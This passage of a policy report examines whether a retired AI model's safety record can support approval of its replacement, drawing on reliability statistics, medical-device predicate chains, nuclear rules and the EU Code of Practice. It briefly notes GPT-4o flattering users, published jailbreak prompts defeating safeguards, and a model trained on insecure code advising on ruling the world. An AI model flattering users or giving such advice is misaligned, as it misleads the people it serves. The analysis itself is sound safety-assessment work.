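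A's record supports B only if people also use B as they used A. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability is defined only for a particular environment, and that nobody can measure how stressful one environment is compared with another. Suppose 1% of A's requests are long tasks that it carries out by itself, and it fails seriously on one in 1,000 of them. The rest are short questions, and it fails seriously on one in 100,000 of those. Its overall failure rate is about 0.00002. If B has the same failure rate as A on each kind of request, but people use it for long tasks 20% of the time, its overall rate is about 0.0002, ten times A's.

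A record without failures is weak evidence of safety unless someone would have noticed the failures. Operators know when a reactor fails to shut down, but a user may not notice subtly wrong medical advice, and many of the users whom GPT-4o flattered gave it a thumbs-up. If users and monitors notice only one serious failure in ten, the true failure rate is ten times the recorded one, and the upper bound supported by a record with no failures is also ten times higher. Some results are inconclusive. *AgentS4D* includes these in one of its rates and leaves them out of another. A cautious assessor would count them as failures.

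Attackers cause a deeper problem because they don't choose requests at random. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards may be so unlikely to come from an ordinary user that it adds almost nothing to the probability of failure on demand. But an attacker can find and publish it, and thousands of people can then paste it in, so the failure probability may rise overnight with no change to the model. A's success in resisting last year's attacks is also weak evidence of how B will fare against attacks that people have yet to design for it.

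A developer could avoid part of this problem by treating a whole attack as one demand, for example a week's work by a skilled team with a fixed budget. The failure probability is then the chance that such a team succeeds. The developer could afford perhaps ten or twenty such attacks, so *c* would matter a great deal. The teams would have to work separately for the results to be independent.

The method fails completely where B has abilities that A lacked. In the previous section's example, where the failure is that the model completes an attack on a company's network, a realistic value of *c* would be close to zero. The formula then gives a worst case of 1, which no amount of testing reduces, so the assessor has to drop A from the calculation and judge B by its own tests.

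### Claims for which the method works

The old system's record can support only narrow claims about the new one, for a fixed job where honest users send much the same requests as before and someone eventually finds out whether the answer was right.

Suppose a company uses a language model to read the totals from its suppliers' invoices, and its accountants find any errors when they reconcile the payments. Model A has read 3,000 invoices without a mistake, so by the 3/*n* rule the company is 95% confident that A's error rate is below 0.1%. It is also 80% confident that the replacement, model B, is no worse at this job. If B then reads 100 invoices correctly, its worst-case expected error rate is about 0.21%. If the company ignored A's record and started by treating all error rates as equally likely, the expected rate would be 0.98%, and B would have to read about 475 invoices correctly to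 bring it down to 0.21%. The company could reasonably use this result to shorten B's test when a developer retires A at short notice, but not to claim that B is safe for anything else.

The method also suits some of the parts around a model. A developer that adds a filter to an unchanged model has a good argument for a high *c* if the filter only blocks answers, because any dangerous answer that gets through would also have got through before. Salako and colleagues make the same argument about adding an independent safety monitor. Some doubt must remain, since additions occasionally do harm. If another model answers the blocked requests, as happens with Claude Fable, its answers can be dangerous too, so the argument needs further evidence.

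A value of *c* is harder to justify when the network itself changes. For a corrected bug, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a cautious figure, since programmers are more likely to improve a program than to make it worse. That reasoning applies to a model retrained specifically to fail less often in the way at issue, but not to one retrained for another purpose, such as to make it better at programming, where any change in safety is a side effect.

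A developer can also look at how its earlier replacements turned out. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has succeeded in all *n* of its past uses. Starting from no opinion, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the invoice company's last three changes of model all did no worse, this gives 4/5, which could be the source of a figure of 80%. Reaching 99% would take 98 successes in a row. In the benchmark of nine product families, five improved and four got worse, so the same calculation gives 6/11, or about 0.55. Counting as failures only the two that got worse by more than sampling noise raises it to 8/11, or about 0.73.

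These figures assume that the next replacement resembles the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no accepted measure of similarity between software products, and a fine-tuned model shouldn't be counted together with one from a new pretraining run. Developers also often know only that a past replacement seemed no worse than its predecessor.

The most direct evidence for *c* comes from running both models on the same requests. For example, the comparison of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 could justify a value very close to 1 for tasks like those in the benchmark. The developer cannot also count those tests as B's failure-free tests, because that would use the same evidence twice.

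Because any value of *c* is partly a judgment, Littlewood and colleagues recommend checking how much the conclusion depends on it. If the invoice company lowered its confidence from 80% to 55%, it would have to run more tests to show the same error rate. It could also hand over the work gradually. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) proposes this for self-driving cars, starting with a small deployment that grows as safe operation builds confidence. This limits the harm from an early mistake and lets B start building its own record.

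## Long series of small changes

A developer that replaces model A with model B will probably replace B with C a few months later, and C with D. If it compares each model only with the one before, every comparison can be sound even though the models gradually get worse. After enough releases, the developer may be selling a model that no assessor would have accepted as a direct replacement for A.

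### How small losses add up

Suppose model A refuses 98% of dangerous requests, and the developer lets the refusal rate drop by up to one percentage point with each release. After 20 releases, the rate could be as low as 78%. The model would then answer 22% of dangerous requests, 11 times as many as A, although every release met the developer's standard. At seven weeks per release, the gap between versions 6.1 and 6.2 of OpenAI's Sol, 20 releases would take less than three years.

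Doubts add up in the same way. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident, at each release, that the new model is no worse than the last. In the worst case, no two judgments are ever wrong together, so after 20 releases there is a 20% chance that one was wrong, and the assessor can be only 80% confident that the latest model is no worse than A. If the judgments are independent, the figure is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. With 95% confidence at each step, it is 36% for independent judgments and zero in the worst case. A later improvement may make up for a bad release, but the assessor can't tell that from the comparisons alone.

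Lower confidence that B is no worse than A makes A's record much less useful. In the example from Littlewood and colleagues, 99% confidence gives B a worst-case expected probability of failure of 0.021 before any testing. At 80% confidence, it is 0.211.

### Medical devices cleared by comparison

The best-documented example of a long chain is the approval of medical devices in the United States. The riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, need full premarket approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which involves clinical trials. Most others go through a process called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The predicate may have reached the market in the same way. More than 3,000 devices a year take this route, according to RAPS (2023), a society for regulatory specialists.

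Congress created the 510(k) process in 1976 as a temporary measure, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review requested by the FDA. The FDA then had to sort every device on the market into risk classes. The review found that nobody had ever systematically assessed the safety or effectiveness of the individual devices on sale before 1976, to which all later predicates trace back. A clearance therefore established only that a device was as safe and effective as its predicate.

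The Institute of Medicine concluded that 510(k) could not become a real test of safety as long as the standard was equivalence to any earlier device. It recommended replacing the process once the FDA had enough information to design a better one. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) still describes 510(k) as the main route to the American market.

Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, traced the ancestors of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. Surgeons implant these sheets to support weak tissue. The predicates, the earlier devices with which the new meshes were compared, were on average only about four and a half years older. But the typical mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and 97% of the devices in the network descended from six that were on sale before 1976. Eleven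 meshes had more than 100 descendants each, and Zargar and Carr found no public clinical evidence for any of the eleven.

Of the 74 new meshes with known predicates, 12 descended from meshes that manufacturers had recalled for flaws in design or materials. The new meshes may not have had the same flaws, because "equivalent" devices can differ a good deal. However, the FDA later moved meshes for pelvic organ prolapse into its highest risk class, which requires full approval. The kind that surgeons implant through the vagina had been on the market for years before its first full review. After that review, in 2019, the FDA ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling it because they had not shown that it was safe and effective.

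A chain can also lead to a different kind of device. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) call this predicate creep in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*. They describe a DePuy hip implant that combined three characteristics of earlier implants. Because each characteristic had a predicate, the implant went on sale without clinical testing, and it was later recalled for shedding particles. They also traced a surgical robot, the da Vinci Si, through a family tree of 50 devices in 15 product categories, including gauze and operating tables.

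### The evidence from recalls

The FDA puts a recall in Class I when the device is likely to cause serious harm or death. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 510(k) devices with Class I recalls from 2017 to 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates the researchers could identify, 56 (44%) had a predicate with its own Class I recall. Devices cleared using such a predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a later Class I recall as matched devices.

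*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) covers a much larger group of 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018, of which 11.4% had a Class I or II recall by the end of 2020. The probability of a recall was 9.3 percentage points higher for devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls, but fewer than 1% of devices had such predicates. Both papers report associations, which may arise because some types of device are more dangerous than others, whatever their ancestry.

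The process has a reasonable defence. The Institute of Medicine itself saw no public health crisis, and thought that long use gave some confidence even in devices that nobody had formally assessed. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* puts the probability of a recall within nine years at 12.6% for 510(k) devices and 32.0% for devices with full approval. For Class I recalls, the figures are 0.9% and 5.8%. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* cites a finding that 510(k) devices accounted for 80 of the 113 most serious recalls (71%) from 2005 to 2009, but nearly all the devices that the FDA reviews take this route.

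The comparison with full approval is weaker evidence than it seems, because regulators reserve full approval for the devices most likely to kill someone if they fail. Recalls also depend on somebody noticing a problem, and the Institute of Medicine found the data on devices in use too poor to judge their safety. The low recall rates do suggest that approval by comparison works well enough for most simple devices, but they are much weaker evidence about devices at the end of a long chain of such approvals.

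A constant standard can still allow drift, just as a fixed limit of one point per release allows losses to add up over many releases. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* compared the wording of submissions and found that the standard for equivalence may not have changed since 2003. That would mean the FDA has not become more lenient, but it would not rule out drift.

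A thorough first assessment doesn't prevent the problem either. Manufacturers can change fully approved devices by submitting supplements, and only 1.2% of these are the type that requires clinical data. In *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues (2023) followed 373 devices through nearly 10,800 supplements and found that each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall.

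They also describe two brands of defibrillator lead, the wire that connects the device to the heart. Both reached the market through supplements to approvals granted in the 1990s, and their manufacturers recalled them after surgeons had implanted them in hundreds of thousands of patients. The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove the changes caused the recalls, because a heavily used device may have more changes and more recalls.

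### Comparing every release with the same model

The simplest remedy is to keep A as the reference for every later release. This takes far fewer trials than tightening the limit at each step. Suppose A fails on 1% of test requests, and the developer wants the failure rate to rise by no more than one percentage point over 20 releases. If it compares each release with the last, it can allow a rise of only 0.05 points each time. The number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a non-inferiority test would need about 490,000 trials per model instead of about 1,200. If the developer compares every release with A, it can keep the one-point margin and the 1,200 trials.

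However, simulations in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) showed that a fixed reference has a weakness. The paper studies medical software that its manufacturer keeps retraining. It borrows the term "bio-creep" from drug trials, where a series of treatments that are each "no worse" than the last can gradually become less effective.

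They discuss ContaCT, a real product that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. Its sensitivity (the share of blockages it detects) was 87%, and its specificity (the share of scans without a blockage that it correctly identifies) was 89%. Suppose a manufacturer starts from these figures, and an update passes if it is at most five points worse on each measure and better on at least one. In one simulation, each update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, with the two measures switching roles each time. Applied to ContaCT's figures and measured exactly, this pattern gives these results.

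| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | 89% | | |
| 1 | 84.5% | 90.25% | Passes | Passes |
| 2 | 85.75% | 87.75% | Passes | Fails, being worse on both |
| 20 | 74.5% | 76.5% | Passes | Fails |

Comparison with the original works well here. In another simulation, however, the software improved for a while, then alternated between periods of decline and improvement. Comparison with the original did worst, because the software had become so much better than the original that it could decline a long way and still pass, and patients would have lost most of the improvement.

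Feng and colleagues therefore tested a policy that compares each update with every previously approved version. In their simulations, this controlled the drift without greatly reducing the number of good updates that passed. A language model developer could get most of the benefit by comparing each release with A and the best release since A, as long as it kept both checkpoints.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such methods control errors only when the data come from the same population throughout. The way people use language models changes within months, so the developer would have to rerun A on recent requests instead of relying on its old scores.

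### Reviewing the whole system at intervals

Nuclear regulators outside the United States mostly rely on periodic safety reviews. International Atomic Energy Agency guidance recommends one about every ten years, and Britain makes regular reviews a condition of a reactor's licence. The operator examines 14 subjects, including the design, the actual condition of the equipment, ageing, accident analysis and staffing. It compares the plant with current standards as well as those in force when it was built, then assesses all the findings together. This combined assessment should show whether many small changes, each acceptable alone, add up to a problem.

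The United States doesn't require these reviews. It relies more on continuous inspection, and on operators updating their safety reports at least every two years to include the effects of their changes. The updates ensure that engineers judge the next change under 10 CFR 50.59 against the current plant, but they also move the baseline for that comparison.

The Nuclear Energy Institute's guidance on that rule treats a rise in the radiation dose from an accident as minimal if it uses up no more than 10% of the gap between the calculated dose and the regulatory limit. Suppose the dose is 5 units and the limit is 25. The first change may add 2 units, the next 1.8, and so on. After 20 such changes the dose could be 22.6, more than four times the original, without a licence amendment. The guidance also sets lower ceilings for particular accidents, which would often stop the rise sooner. Updating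 the report gives engineers a running total to compare with a fixed limit, but it doesn't prevent drift.

Developers retire language models after one or two years, so a ten-year interval is too long, and the review would have to cover a developer's whole line of models. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports are fairly close to such a review. The EU's *Code of Practice* requires a developer to reassess its safety framework at least every 12 months, but the reassessment mainly checks whether the developer's procedures are adequate and whether it has followed them, and a developer could follow every procedure while its models slowly got worse.

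A regulator can also make approvals expire. Tinglong Dai, a Johns Hopkins researcher, has suggested that the FDA might revoke an AI device's clearance after five years if there is no public clinical data or other proof that it works in practice, according to Healthcare Dive. Expiry puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas under periodic review the regulator may have to prove that something has gone wrong. But neither helps much if the reviewers start by assuming that the system is safe, as the Nimrod team did.

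### Approving a range of changes in advance

The FDA used to approve only "locked" medical algorithms, which could not change without a further review. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers agree future changes beforehand. Congress put the idea into law in 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The agreement is called a predetermined change control plan, and it has three parts:

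- a description of the planned modifications, which must keep the device within its intended use;
- a modification protocol, which covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update, with the criteria that the update must meet;
- an impact assessment, which sets out the benefits and risks of the modifications and how the protocol deals with them.

If an update is on the list and passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it without another submission. If it fails, the old version stays in use. A change outside the plan goes through the normal process.

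An early example was Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software guides medical staff who are not ultrasound specialists as they take pictures of the heart. The FDA's rule for this type of device requires a protocol that states how large a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and how the manufacturer will test the changes it covers. The FDA has since authorised plans for changes to other AI devices.

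A plan limits drift only if the tests in it do. Feng and colleagues noted that the 2019 proposal did not specify a design for the approval procedure, and that a manufacturer had good reason to list as many changes as the FDA would allow. If the protocol compared each update only with the previous one, the FDA could approve 20 successive declines in a single decision. Congress did prevent one kind of chain by requiring any later manufacturer that cites the device as a predicate to use the version the FDA authorised, not one changed under the plan.

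Plans like these would suit the filters around a language model. A developer could agree to retrain a filter every month on new attacks, as long as it still blocked 99% of a hidden test set and wrongly blocked no more harmless requests than the first version. Further training of the model itself is much harder to plan for, because the developer would have to describe the effects in advance. Betley and colleagues, for example, probably would not have predicted that training a model on insecure code would lead it to give advice on ruling the world.

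### Chains under the EU's Code

The Code appears to prevent the kind of chain that 510(k) allows, in which the small allowances in each comparison can accumulate. Suppose a developer fully assesses model A, then releases B as "similarly safe or safer" and skips the outside evaluation. The developer can't then use B as the reference for C, because a model released since July 2025 can be a safe reference model only if it has completed the full assessment, which includes the outside evaluation. The developer must compare C with A or finish assessing B.

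For these comparisons, the Code also defines a model as a single version, so a changed A counts as a different model even if it keeps its name. The benchmarks must be state of the art, which in practice means running new tests on both A and C. The Code accepts older, unassessed models as references, much as 510(k) accepts devices from before 1976, but it doesn't accept their successors without assessment.

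Two gaps remain. Because the Code treats each risk separately, a developer could apparently compare a model with one reference for cyberattacks and another for manipulation. The DePuy hip implant shows the danger, since each of its features had an accepted precedent but nobody had tested them together. The second gap concerns changes to a single model. A developer need not repeat parts of the model's earlier assessment that are "still appropriate", and legally a model remains the same one through all its later training. If the developer considers only the latest update when judging each part, it could reuse the same evidence many times while the model moves steadily further from the version originally assessed.

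If a reference model loses its status, perhaps after a serious incident, the developer has six months to replace it or finish the skipped work. This is stricter than the American rule for medical devices, which lets manufacturers cite a predicate even after its Class I recall.

Six months is still a long time for this industry, and a developer might replace B before the work on it was due. A shorter deadline would make sense if A lost its status because of a dangerous flaw that B probably shares. The rule also works only if someone discovers the flaw in A. Developers have little reason to keep testing a retired model, even if the exemptions for several newer models depend on it.
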